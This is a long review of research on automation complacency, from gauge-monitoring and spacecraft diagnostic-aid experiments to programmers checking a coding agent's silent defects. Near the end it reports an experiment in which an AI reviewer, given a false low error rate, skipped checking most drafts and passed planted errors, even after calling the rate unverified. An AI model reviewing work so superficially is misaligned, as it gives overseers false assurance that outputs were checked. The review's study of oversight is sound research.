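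Casner's remedy is to give people less monitoring to do. In a university news release (Leachman, 2015, *Mission Impossible?*), he calls watching a computer work "a job for a robot, not a human being". His case for redesign differs from Moray and Inagaki's, since these pilots missed announcements partly because people cannot keep their minds on a quiet task.

A camera recording also can't show whether a pilot facing the altimeter is reading it or thinking about something else. Gouraud and colleagues found that people's pupils were smaller when their minds wandered, so eye trackers may eventually help to tell the two apart.

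## Comparing operators with a calculated standard, 2004–2008

Moray and Inagaki had asked for a record of how operators check automation and a standard to compare it with, and two research groups tried to supply them. Engineers in Toronto calculated how a person doing the 1993 gauge-monitoring task should divide their looks among its three parts. Psychologists in Berlin worked out which readings a person must open to verify a computer's diagnosis, then recorded which ones people opened.

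### The gauges again, with an eye tracker

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson (2004), of the University of Toronto, began by repeating the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Twenty-four people did the same three tasks, and the software again missed either two or seven faults per block. The number stayed constant for two groups and alternated for two others, one starting with two missed faults and the other with seven. They also asked participants about their trust in the automation and used an infrared tracker to record, 30 times a second, where each person was looking.

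People with constant, highly reliable software caught the smallest share of failures. They also looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups, which researchers could only suspect from the 1993 scores. In the 1993 experiment, people whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose software missed two. In Toronto, however, the group with the less reliable software looked more and caught more, as Moray's rational operator would. Constant reliability therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people look away.

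To judge whether anyone checked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson still needed a best rate.

### A cost for each way of dividing attention

Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, splits the screen into three areas, one for each task. A person makes x looks per second at the gauges, y at the tracking display and z at the fuel display. Moray had earlier put the shortest look in real work at about half a second for experienced operators. Bagheri and Jamieson allowed their beginners a full second, so

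x + y + z ≤ 1.

Each task has a cost between 0 and 1. For the gauges it is the share of automation failures the person misses. For tracking it is the share of time the aircraft spends outside its target area, and for fuel the share of time the tanks are outside their limits. The total is the sum,

total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z).

Each of the three curves starts at 1 for a person who never looks at that area and falls to 0 for a person who looks at nothing else. Bagheri and Jamieson also assumed that each curve is nearly flat at both ends, so looking very rarely achieves almost nothing, as does looking more often once past a certain rate. Each curve is shaped like a stretched, backward S, and two numbers set its position and steepness.

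To find those numbers, the researchers had people look at one area at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how badly these people did. Five people supplied the data for tracking and three for fuel. The fuel scores varied a lot because they depended heavily on how each person chose to run the pumps.

The flat start of the gauge curve is doubtful. With a ten-second window, even someone who looks only every 40 seconds should catch about a quarter of the failures. This probably has little effect on the calculated optimum, which lies at a much higher checking rate, and the fitted curve agreed closely with extra measurements.

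The lowest total cost came at these rates:

| Area | Looks per second, software missing 2 faults a block | Looks per second, software missing 7 faults a block | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 0.232 | 0.228 | 4.3 seconds |
| Tracking | 0.651 | 0.654 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fuel | 0.117 | 0.118 | 8.5 seconds |

The three rates add up to one look per second, the most the model allows. The only drawback of a look is that the operator can't look somewhere else at the same time, so the optimum uses every available look. Participants also had to glance at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson treated the optimum as a reference point that nobody could be expected to reach.

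At these rates a person could do all three tasks almost perfectly. This matters for Moray and Inagaki's argument because an optimal operator in this simulation would miss very few failures. Looking regularly every 4.3 seconds puts at least two looks in every ten-second window. Someone who looked equally often but at irregular intervals would miss only about 10% of failures, by the exponential curve used earlier. If the Toronto optimum is roughly right, rational sampling cannot explain missing most of the failures in this task.

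### Why the best rate ignored reliability

The optimal checking rate was nearly the same at both levels of reliability, although the less reliable software failed three and a half times as often as the other. Bagheri and Jamieson explained that failures came at random, with no warning on the screen. An operator therefore has to check just as often to catch a given share of them, however many there are.

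That is true, and it also holds in the checking model from earlier sections, where the chance of a miss, e^(−sw), does not depend on the failure rate. But the best checking rate also depends on the value of catching that share. Catching 90% of seven failures prevents more harm than catching 90% of two, unless each of the two is worse.

In the Toronto model, missing one of two failures is worse than missing one of seven. The penalty for missing every failure is 1 in both cases, so the penalty for a single miss is 1/2 with the better software and 1/7 with the worse. In terms of the stake ratio, the penalty for a miss, M, rises in inverse proportion to the failure rate, λ, so their product and the best checking rate stay the same.

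If every missed failure instead carried the same penalty, the stake ratio would be 3.5 times as large for the worse software. With a ten-second window and irregular looks, the best rate would then be about 7.5 looks a minute higher, provided that checking was worthwhile at both levels.

The experiment provides some justification for scoring by shares. Bagheri and Jamieson report that participants were told the three tasks were equally important, which we can read as giving the gauges a fixed importance regardless of how many failures occurred. But this justification does not easily apply to the 1993 participants, who were told to put tracking and fuel first, and it applies poorly to a power station, where every undetected failure causes separate damage.

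It also conflicts with the third premise of Moray and Inagaki's argument, that highly reliable automation rarely needs checking. If missing every failure always carries a penalty of 1, software that failed once a year would need checking every few seconds, just like software that failed seven times in ten minutes. The only exception would be software that never failed.

Bagheri and Jamieson saw part of the difficulty, noting that the same looking rate would catch almost all the faults if there were no automation, and asking why anyone would automate the gauges at all. They also suggested that less reliable software might be better, because people who find failures more often have more reason to keep looking. In support, they cited Jerison and Wing, who argued in 1963 that detecting a signal rewards the act of looking for one. Someone watching very reliable software mostly has to "look for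 nothing".

The suggestion is risky outside the laboratory. A person who misses 10% of failures misses 0.2 per block with the more reliable software and 0.7 with the less reliable software. The less reliable software would lead to as few misses only if it made people attentive enough to miss less than 3% of its failures.

### Costly looking that improved

The researchers then used the model to calculate the cost of each participant's monitoring pattern. Costs were highest for participants whose software had constant, high reliability, and the difference came from how they monitored the gauges. The cost of their gauge monitoring was significantly above the optimum, but the cost for the groups whose software varied in reliability was not.

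By Moray's definition, this is better evidence of complacency than a low detection score. It is also relevant to the gap between 33% and 82% in the 1993 experiment, where the scores could not show which group was closer to its optimum. If the Toronto participants behaved like the earlier ones, the group that caught fewer failures was further from its optimum.

Counting each failure separately would lower the best rate for the reliable software and so make these participants' monitoring seem better. But they seem to have gained nothing by checking the gauges less. The groups did not differ significantly in their performance at tracking or fuel management, or in the costs the model assigned to their looks at those two areas. With about six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, on this evidence, the participants with the most reliable software were probably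 checking the gauges too little, at least for part of the session.

Bagheri and Jamieson argued instead that the change in this group's monitoring over time was inconsistent with complacency, which other psychologists expected to develop as people spent longer with reliable automation. The group's gauge-monitoring cost rose over the first three blocks and then fell. By the eighth block, these participants were monitoring about as efficiently as everyone else and moving toward the optimum.

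Their argument switches between two meanings of complacency. Moray's definition doesn't depend on how checking changes over time, so someone who checks too rarely for an hour and then improves was complacent for that hour. The improvement counts against the idea that people check too rarely because a long period of reliable automation lulls them into it. Beginners still learning to do three tasks at once would show the same improvement.

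The evidence is modest even against that explanation. Costs rose for the first half hour, as the explanation predicts, and their overall fall across all groups only approached statistical significance (p = 0.09). The comparisons with the optimum are weaker than they look. They have between 44 and 50 degrees of freedom, far too many for groups of about six people, apparently because the researchers counted several blocks from one person as if they came from different people.

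This group's looking rate caught up with the others', but its detection rate stayed significantly lower, so the difference can't be due to how often people looked. They may have looked at the gauges without taking them in, as people did when Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display.

All groups also looked at the tracking display less, and the fuel display more, than the model's optimum, for reasons unrelated to automation. This may be a fault in the model, which assumes that people look at regular intervals. A sensible person watches a fuel tank more closely when the level nears its limit, and again after switching a pump to see whether it worked. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged both problems and thought a model like Carbonell's might have suited the task better.

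### Verifying a computer's diagnosis

Dietrich Manzey and several colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied a different kind of checking. Their participants had to decide whether to believe the automation's output, rather than notice when the automation stopped working.

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Occasionally a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor. A red light comes on, a computer aid displays the cause, and the operator orders a repair, which takes a minute. If the operator ordered the wrong repair, the light stays red and the operator has to control the affected system by hand until a correct repair is finished. Throughout, the operator also records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on an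 icon whenever one appears.

The operator can check the diagnosis before acting on it. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent history are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then stay visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers have a complete record of what each person opened without using an eye tracker.

For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. An operator who opened all of them scored 1, one who opened half scored 0.5, and one who trusted the aid blindly scored 0. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch later described this list as a normative model of "eutactic" sampling, citing Moray and Inagaki.

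Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first results in 2006 and 2008. They warned all participants that the aid could be wrong, but let only some of them experience wrong diagnoses during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that participants with this experience verified later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only warned. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of participants followed it.

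Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then varied the kind of failure. In training, half of their participants met two faults that the aid failed to report. The other half received the same warning, but their aid worked perfectly. During the test, the first group opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid reported nothing wrong, compared with 14 for the second. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group failed to notice before the situation became critical, compared with 80% of the second. The next time the aid missed a fault, the two groups did almost equally well.

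But the experience had no effect on how people treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings on average, and when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, wrong diagnoses in training made people verify diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent.

People therefore seem to adjust how often they check each function of a machine separately, checking more where they have seen failures. A rational operator would do much the same. Warning people that automation may fail seems to have much less effect if they don't see any failures.

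The researchers treated fewer clicks in quiet periods as a sign of greater complacency, but they had no optimal rate for those periods to compare against, so nineteen clicks a minute could be too many or too few.

### Is a complete check the best check?

The researchers did have a standard for diagnoses, which was to open every reading needed for a full check, and no group in the later experiments fully met it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 42 engineering students with an aid came close, opening an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed.

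Full verification specifies the information an operator must open to be certain of a diagnosis, but Moray's optimum depends on whether that certainty is worth the effort of checking. The two standards agree only when that effort is small compared with the loss that checking is expected to prevent.

The 2012 experiment allows a rough calculation, though the times given here for a full check and for recovering from a wrong diagnosis are invented. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. People using it took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the correct repair. Suppose a full check takes 20 of those seconds, and following a wrong diagnosis wastes two minutes on a useless repair and a new search for the cause. Verifying all 19 diagnoses then takes 380 seconds and saves 120 seconds. If lost time were the only consequence, the best policy would be to trust the aid, and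 an operator who verified everything would be sceptical in Moray's terms.

Full verification is worthwhile when the loss from a wrong diagnosis exceeds the value of 380 seconds of the operator's time. Almost any real life-support system would meet that condition, since a wrong repair could suffocate the crew. In the simulation, no crew was at risk, and participants received €70 for completing the study.

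The operator may also do best with a partial check. If the first reading rules out most of the possible errors, the second is less useful, and a laborious last step may not be worth taking. Participants behaved as if they were weighing this. For faults that took two readings to verify, they opened 97.6% of what they needed. The figure fell to 93.1% for faults that needed three or four readings, and to 91.1% for those that also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Moray's account predicts this decline, because checking complicated faults takes more effort, unless wrong diagnoses of those faults are also more likely or more harmful. If participants are scored against a complete check, the same decline counts as growing complacency.

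The effort of checking does not fully explain why operators skipped checks. One version of the aid carried out the whole repair once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, people with this version skipped more of the verification than people who had to do the repair themselves, although verifying took the same steps. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants had got used to leaving repairs to the machine and carried the habit over to verification.

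Whether operators count as complacent also depends on which readings they are expected to check. The 2012 paper distinguishes readings that are necessary to settle a diagnosis from a larger set that are merely relevant to it. Over the session, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening nearly all the necessary ones. This decline suggests growing complacency if the standard is every relevant reading, but Manzey and colleagues interpreted it as participants learning to check efficiently, which fits a standard of only the necessary readings. The 60% in the 2008 experiment refers to relevant readings, so it may exaggerate how far those participants were from a sufficient check.

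The best argument for full verification is that the experimenters asked for it. They told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), participants were warned to do this every time. Someone who agrees to verify every diagnosis but verifies only some has broken that agreement, even if the remaining checks weren't worth the effort. Similarly, an airline can hold its pilots to a checklist without calculating the value of each item.

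Investigators can also apply such a rule without estimating how often the aid fails or how serious a wrong repair would be, and two investigators with the same log will reach the same score. The score has some predictive value. In the 2008 experiment, people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for people who followed it.

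These are good reasons to make full verification a rule of work, but they do not make it optimal. An instruction can require too much or too little checking, and disobeying it is different from misjudging how much attention a machine needs. A participant who opens 93.5% of the necessary readings has departed slightly from the instruction, and could be complacent, eutactic or sceptical in Moray's sense.

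### Opening every reading and still believing the aid

The click records showed that many people followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the information they needed to recognize the error.

| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 |
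| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 |

In the experiment with 42 aided participants, another 14 people diagnosed the same fault without aid, and 13 got it right, so the fault was not especially hard to identify. The aided participants who followed the wrong diagnosis did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings than those who rejected it.

The people who caught the aid's error and those who missed it did differ in how long they spent on each reading. Both groups worked at the same pace while the aid was correct. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as if they had noticed something odd, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggested that the people who missed the error were still carrying out their checks but no longer taking in what they saw.

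Reichenbach and colleagues tested this idea by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues later included the same experiment in their 2012 paper. Of the 11 people who followed the aid, six had not opened everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Only the fifth person knew what all the readings showed and still followed the aid, and they could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had used.

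The explanation remains tentative because there were so few cases. A person might also read a value correctly, decide to trust the aid, and then misremember the value as one that fits the decision. Asking immediately makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

In the two later experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had made every check that the standard required, which makes them hard to place on Moray's scale. Their errors support Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that missing a failure does not prove an operator checked too little. The reason is different, though, because these 16 people had the evidence open in front of them.

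Seeing the aid fail early did help. Half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, participants who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. This difference in checking seems too small to explain the difference in errors. The early failure may have changed how carefully people read the information more than how much of it they opened.

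A long run of correct diagnoses did not make participants noticeably more likely to follow a wrong one. Among those who had not seen the aid fail before, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after twenty. The difference could be due to chance, but, like the improvement in Toronto, it runs against the idea that complacency builds up with good experience. Trust did build up. It fell sharply after an early failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the extra checking, recorded in participants' clicks, lasted until the end of the session. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much they checked.

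## The response from complacency researchers and later use, 2010–2026

Raja Parasuraman had led the gauge-monitoring experiments and Dietrich Manzey the AutoCAMS ones. In 2010 they published a review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which includes a reply to Moray and Inagaki. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of the objection but rejected the sampling theorem as a standard, and they proposed a working definition of complacency that later authors have often used.

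### What Parasuraman and Manzey accepted and disputed

Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that an operator can have good reason to leave automation unwatched for a while. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises their view that operators with several duties seem to favour the manual ones, which may be rational, especially when the automation is very reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey also agreed that researchers should judge complacency by how a person monitors, whether or not that person catches the failure. This was a change for Parasuraman, whose 1993 paper had treated missed failures as complacency.

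Complacency researchers objected that the sampling theorem is hard to apply outside simple laboratory tasks. Senders knew the bandwidth of his dials because he had set it himself. A control room also has text messages, alarms and readings that change when the operator intervenes, and their bandwidths are unclear. The researchers also objected that the theorem leaves out the cost of looking and the value of what the operator sees, so it requires more looks at a trivial gauge that moves quickly than at a vital one that moves slowly.

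These complaints are fair, and Moray had made similar ones in 2004. But they don't refute his conclusion, which requires only that there is a best way to divide attention and that it leaves gaps between checks longer than the detection window. Parasuraman and Manzey removed the weakest part of the argument by rejecting the theorem, which does not on its own imply missed failures.

They preferred models that include costs and values, such as SEEV, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed to predict where pilots look. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. A display attracts more looks if it stands out, if it often has something new to show and if the information matters. It attracts fewer if looking at it takes effort, such as turning the head. In a simple version,

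pull of a display = k₁ × salience − k₂ × effort + k₃ × expectancy + k₄ × value,

where the four ks are weights, and each display receives a share of the person's looks that depends on its pull. The display of a reliable autopilot has low expectancy and high value, so the model predicts that pilots will look at it now and then.

SEEV mainly describes what people do. To turn it into a standard for what they should do, researchers usually keep only expectancy and value, because a good observer shouldn't be distracted by a bright light or put off by having to turn their head. Even without the effort term, each look still takes time away from other displays.

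Even with all four terms, SEEV doesn't give a best checking rate. Expectancy, value and effort correspond roughly to the checking model's failure rate, cost of a miss and cost of a check, but no SEEV term corresponds to the detection window. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours and a miss costs 100,000 times as much as a check. The best rate is 2.8 checks a minute if failures stay visible for one minute, but only about one check every two minutes if they stay visible for ten, even though both cases could have the same SEEV ratings.

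### A definition that requires a consequence

The 2010 working definition of complacency has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than "some standard or optimal value", and this has an observable effect on the system's performance, such as an unnoticed malfunction. The second part is close to Moray's own definition. The third makes the definition depend on the outcome, which Parasuraman and Manzey had agreed to set aside.

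Suppose many operators each supervise a machine that fails once in 100 hours, and the penalty for missing a failure is 10,000 times the penalty for a check. If they all check at half the best rate for a 40-hour week, about 27% of them will miss at least one failure. By the 2010 definition, only those 27% can be complacent that week, although the other 73% checked at the same rate.

The definition also requires the poor monitoring to have caused the effect, which is hard to establish for a single failure. The half-rate operator misses 77% of failures and the eutactic operator misses 60%. If the half-rate operator's checks are a random half of the eutactic operator's, the eutactic operator would also have missed about 77% of the failures that the half-rate operator misses. Only the other 23% of those misses result from checking too seldom, and an investigator usually can't tell which ones they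 are.

The requirements are more compatible when applied to groups. In an experiment with hundreds of failures, researchers can compare people who check more with people who check less, and attribute the difference in misses to the difference in checking. They can also count slow responses as an effect, so they can find one even if nobody misses a failure. If people could check much less often than the supposed optimum without measurable harm, the optimum would probably be wrong.

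Used this way, though, the consequence is evidence that a standard is sensible, not part of what makes a particular person complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's theoretical model seems consistent with this. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* says that complacency in that model changes as a person works with the automation and affects how they allocate attention, which "may or may not lead to errors". The model therefore allows complacency without errors, while the definition excludes it.

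The words "standard or" also make the definition easier to apply. When nobody can calculate an optimum, researchers can use a rule instead, as Manzey's group did with its list of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Such a rule is not an optimum, so researchers should say which they are using.

### The optimum in later definitions

Merritt and colleagues adopted the definition in 2019, describing complacent monitoring as "suboptimal or below a normative rate". They also repeated Moray and Inagaki's complaint, calling it "somewhat circular" to infer complacency only when an error has occurred. They aimed to measure *complacency potential*, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little.

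The existing complacency questionnaire was about 25 years old and mostly measured trust in particular machines. One item asked whether people felt safer depositing money at an ATM than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation, many of them set in situations with a heavy workload, and gave them to 475 people recruited online. The answers formed two scales, one about using automation to ease workload and the other about monitoring it. Respondents also read scenarios with different levels of risk and said how often they would check the automation in each.

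The researchers counted less intended checking as more complacency. Attitudes toward monitoring predicted this measure moderately well (a correlation of −0.42), while attitudes toward easing workload did not. The same questionnaire measured both attitudes and intended checking, and people may not check as they say they would.

Merritt and colleagues included an optimum in their definition, but they scored more checking as better and did not calculate how often a person should check in any of the scenarios. A respondent who would rarely check a low-risk system during a busy period could therefore be eutactic but score as complacent. A respondent who would check everything constantly gets the best score, although Moray would call that person sceptical.

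The 2023 *Survey* reviews models of human operators that engineers can use to test whether an aircraft and its crew will be safe together. An engineer simulating a pilot who watches an autopilot has to specify how often the pilot looks. The *Survey* includes complacency among the "hidden states" of an operator, alongside workload, trust and boredom, and notes that many of these are difficult to define precisely or measure directly. It repeats the 2010 definition of complacency, including the "sub-optimal frequency" of monitoring, but gives no method for calculating the optimal frequency.

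Innes-Jones raised this problem in 2012, objecting that the definition applies only where the optimal behaviour is known. This is slightly unfair to Parasuraman and Manzey, because Innes-Jones's summary omits their alternative of a standard. But the objection is right about most accidents; for example, nobody has calculated how often a construction worker should consider whether they need a hard hat.

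Innes-Jones proposed replacing "complacency" with two terms. *Risk perception* is how likely and how serious a person thinks a danger is, and *risk tolerance* is how much risk they will accept to reach a goal. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy. An operator who checks too seldom because they think the machine fails once a year, when it fails once a month, needs better information. That information would not help an operator who already knows the failure rate but cares little about the consequences.

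Investigators can sometimes tell that someone has misjudged a risk without knowing the optimum. Innes-Jones cites a 2008 study by Dillon and Tinsley, in which managers who had experienced a near miss thought the danger less likely and made riskier decisions than managers who had not. A near miss is usually evidence that something can go wrong, so it should offer little reassurance. Innes-Jones also cites studies by Hunter suggesting that people who do dangerous things are more often wrong about the risk than unusually willing to accept it.

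The proposed remedies still need an optimum. Innes-Jones recommends that organisations lower their tolerance for risk, but doesn't say how they would know when it was low enough. Another suggestion is to disguise safety measures where possible, because people who know about them take more risks. If a safety harness makes a fall less harmful, a rational worker has reason to take a little less care. Hiding the protection would keep that worker's estimate of the danger too high, and so could make them sceptical in Moray's sense.

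### Programmers checking an AI agent

Most recent work on supervising automation concerns AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task on request. A coding agent, for example, writes and edits software, and a programmer decides whether to accept the result. The programmer is usually looking for a mistake in finished work, so there may be no short window for detecting it. Checking still takes time, and a missed mistake can cause harm later.

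For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed twelve regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. Developers in Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly settled for "good-enough supervision", such as treating passed tests as proof that code was correct. Both accounts fit the idea that people weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefit. But they rely largely on what people said about themselves, and neither team calculated how much checking would have been best.

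In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an obvious defect and one with a silent defect. Automatic checks flagged the obvious defect with a message but passed the silent one. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before accepting its work.

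Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required automatic check, but often it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Entering a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

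The table follows the silent defects through each stage of checking.

| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any method | 10 | 18 |

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Afterwards they were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised and fixed significantly more defects. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, though practice could have had the same effect. Because they improved, fading attention probably does not explain most of the misses, although *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites evidence that monitoring can deteriorate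 within 5 to 15 minutes.

### Do these programmers weigh costs?

The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, and half of the attempts that passed the automatic checks contained a silent defect. Moray and Inagaki's argument applies to people who rarely check a machine that rarely fails, so the participants had little excuse under it, except that they did not know how often the agent failed.

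Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Suppose five extra minutes were always enough to find a defect. With defects in half of the code that passed, the extra time would be worthwhile whenever a missed defect did more harm than the loss of ten minutes of the programmer's time. This figure is rough, because the longer times include repairs and some tasks were harder than others. But in real software, a hidden billing error would usually do much more harm than that.

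Missing a defect in the experiment may have had no consequences for the participants. One told the researchers that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth much effort. That person's monitoring may have been eutactic if only the consequences for them count. Dissanayake and colleagues did not set a penalty for missed defects or compare tasks with different stakes, so they could not test whether people checked more when a miss had worse consequences.

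The idea that people skip checks that aren't worth the effort fits less well with how confident they were. Someone who skips a check for that reason should realise that the code may still be wrong. Yet participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unfixed. Some people interviewed earlier said they knowingly skipped checks, but most participants in the experiment seem to have believed their solutions were correct.

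It also fits poorly with the 23 cases in which people did extra checking but never tested anything specific to the task. These checks took time and were unlikely to reveal the defect. A person who understood this would have chosen a better test or skipped the extra checks. In another five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much like the AutoCAMS participants who opened the right readings and still believed the aid.

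Skill seems to have mattered more than willingness to check. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In the checking model, an operator whose checks often miss failures should check either more or not at all, depending on the stakes. The less experienced programmers could make that choice only if they knew their checks were poor, but they were not correspondingly less confident.

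### After a visible failure

Many interviewees said that an AI's mistakes made them pay attention again. The experiment provides some evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between.

A rational checker would also check more after a visible failure, since it suggests that the agent fails more often than they had thought. But one success should not undo most of that increase. Suppose a participant starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Their best estimate of the rate is 67% after one failure, and 50% after a failure and then a success. If they caught half of the defects immediately after the failure, then under the checking model they would catch about a third after the success, compared with the 9% caught in the experiment.

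The difference is too uncertain to show that people overreact to a single success. If each of the 11 defects had a one-in-three chance of being caught, participants would catch one or none about 8% of the time. Those 11 cases also came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing the silent defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a difference, but call the result suggestive.

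Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the obvious defect in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. These similar rates are weak evidence that visible failures have no lasting effect, because everyone had seen an obvious defect by the second round, and about half of the "before" cases therefore also came after a visible failure.

### Counting checks when the work is thinking

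To use Moray's scale, researchers must measure how much a person checks, which is difficult when checking is mostly reading and thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Inactivity could therefore mean careful reading, even though it would look like neglect in a keystroke log.

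Eye movements were not a reliable guide either. Across all silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect. But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other.

People's own ratings of their checking were more useful, although their confidence ratings did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. The same 16 people rated their checking almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed than for the one they missed. The checking ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not generally check more.

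### Checking against a stated price

An experimenter can set the penalty for a miss in advance instead of guessing it. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which showed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the stakes. This is stronger evidence than interviews that people respond to these factors, but they can respond in the right direction and still check too much or too little.

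Lijo's own experiment, described earlier, has both a price and a break-even error rate (4.5%), though the reviewer was an AI model. In another part, Lijo planted errors in 30% of drafts but told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40. When told the true rate, it always checked something and let no errors through.

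Given the stated values for checks and errors, using the false failure rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. The reviewer's checking was roughly eutactic for the rate it had been given but complacent for the true one. Moray's categories don't specify which rate to use when the operator has been misinformed. An investigator should probably use the rate the operator had reason to believe when assigning blame, but needs the true rate to prevent errors.

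Warning the reviewer did not help much. In another version, Lijo also instructed it to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected the planted error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all of its misses came from not looking. The checking model fits this kind of failure well but fits the human programmers' failures poorly, because they usually looked and often failed to find or recognise the evidence. Results from AI reviewers may therefore make human oversight seem easier to improve than it is.

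Other researchers set a reliability target instead of a price. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites work called READY, which calculated how much human review two AI systems needed to reach 76% reliability. The systems' accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points, but one needed 39.2% review and the other 29.6%. An organisation could use such an amount of review as a standard in the sense of the 2010 definition, but that amount would be optimal only if 76% were the level at which further review stopped being worthwhile.

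Lijo calculates a break-even point for people at work from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants answered a business question that looked ordinary but that the AI model GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got it right. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added about one wrong answer for every four consultants, so using it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

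A wrong answer to a real client would probably cost more than that, but the result doesn't show that the consultants were complacent. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged correctly that little depended on an answer in an experiment. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations, and that researchers could tell them apart by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI is wrong.
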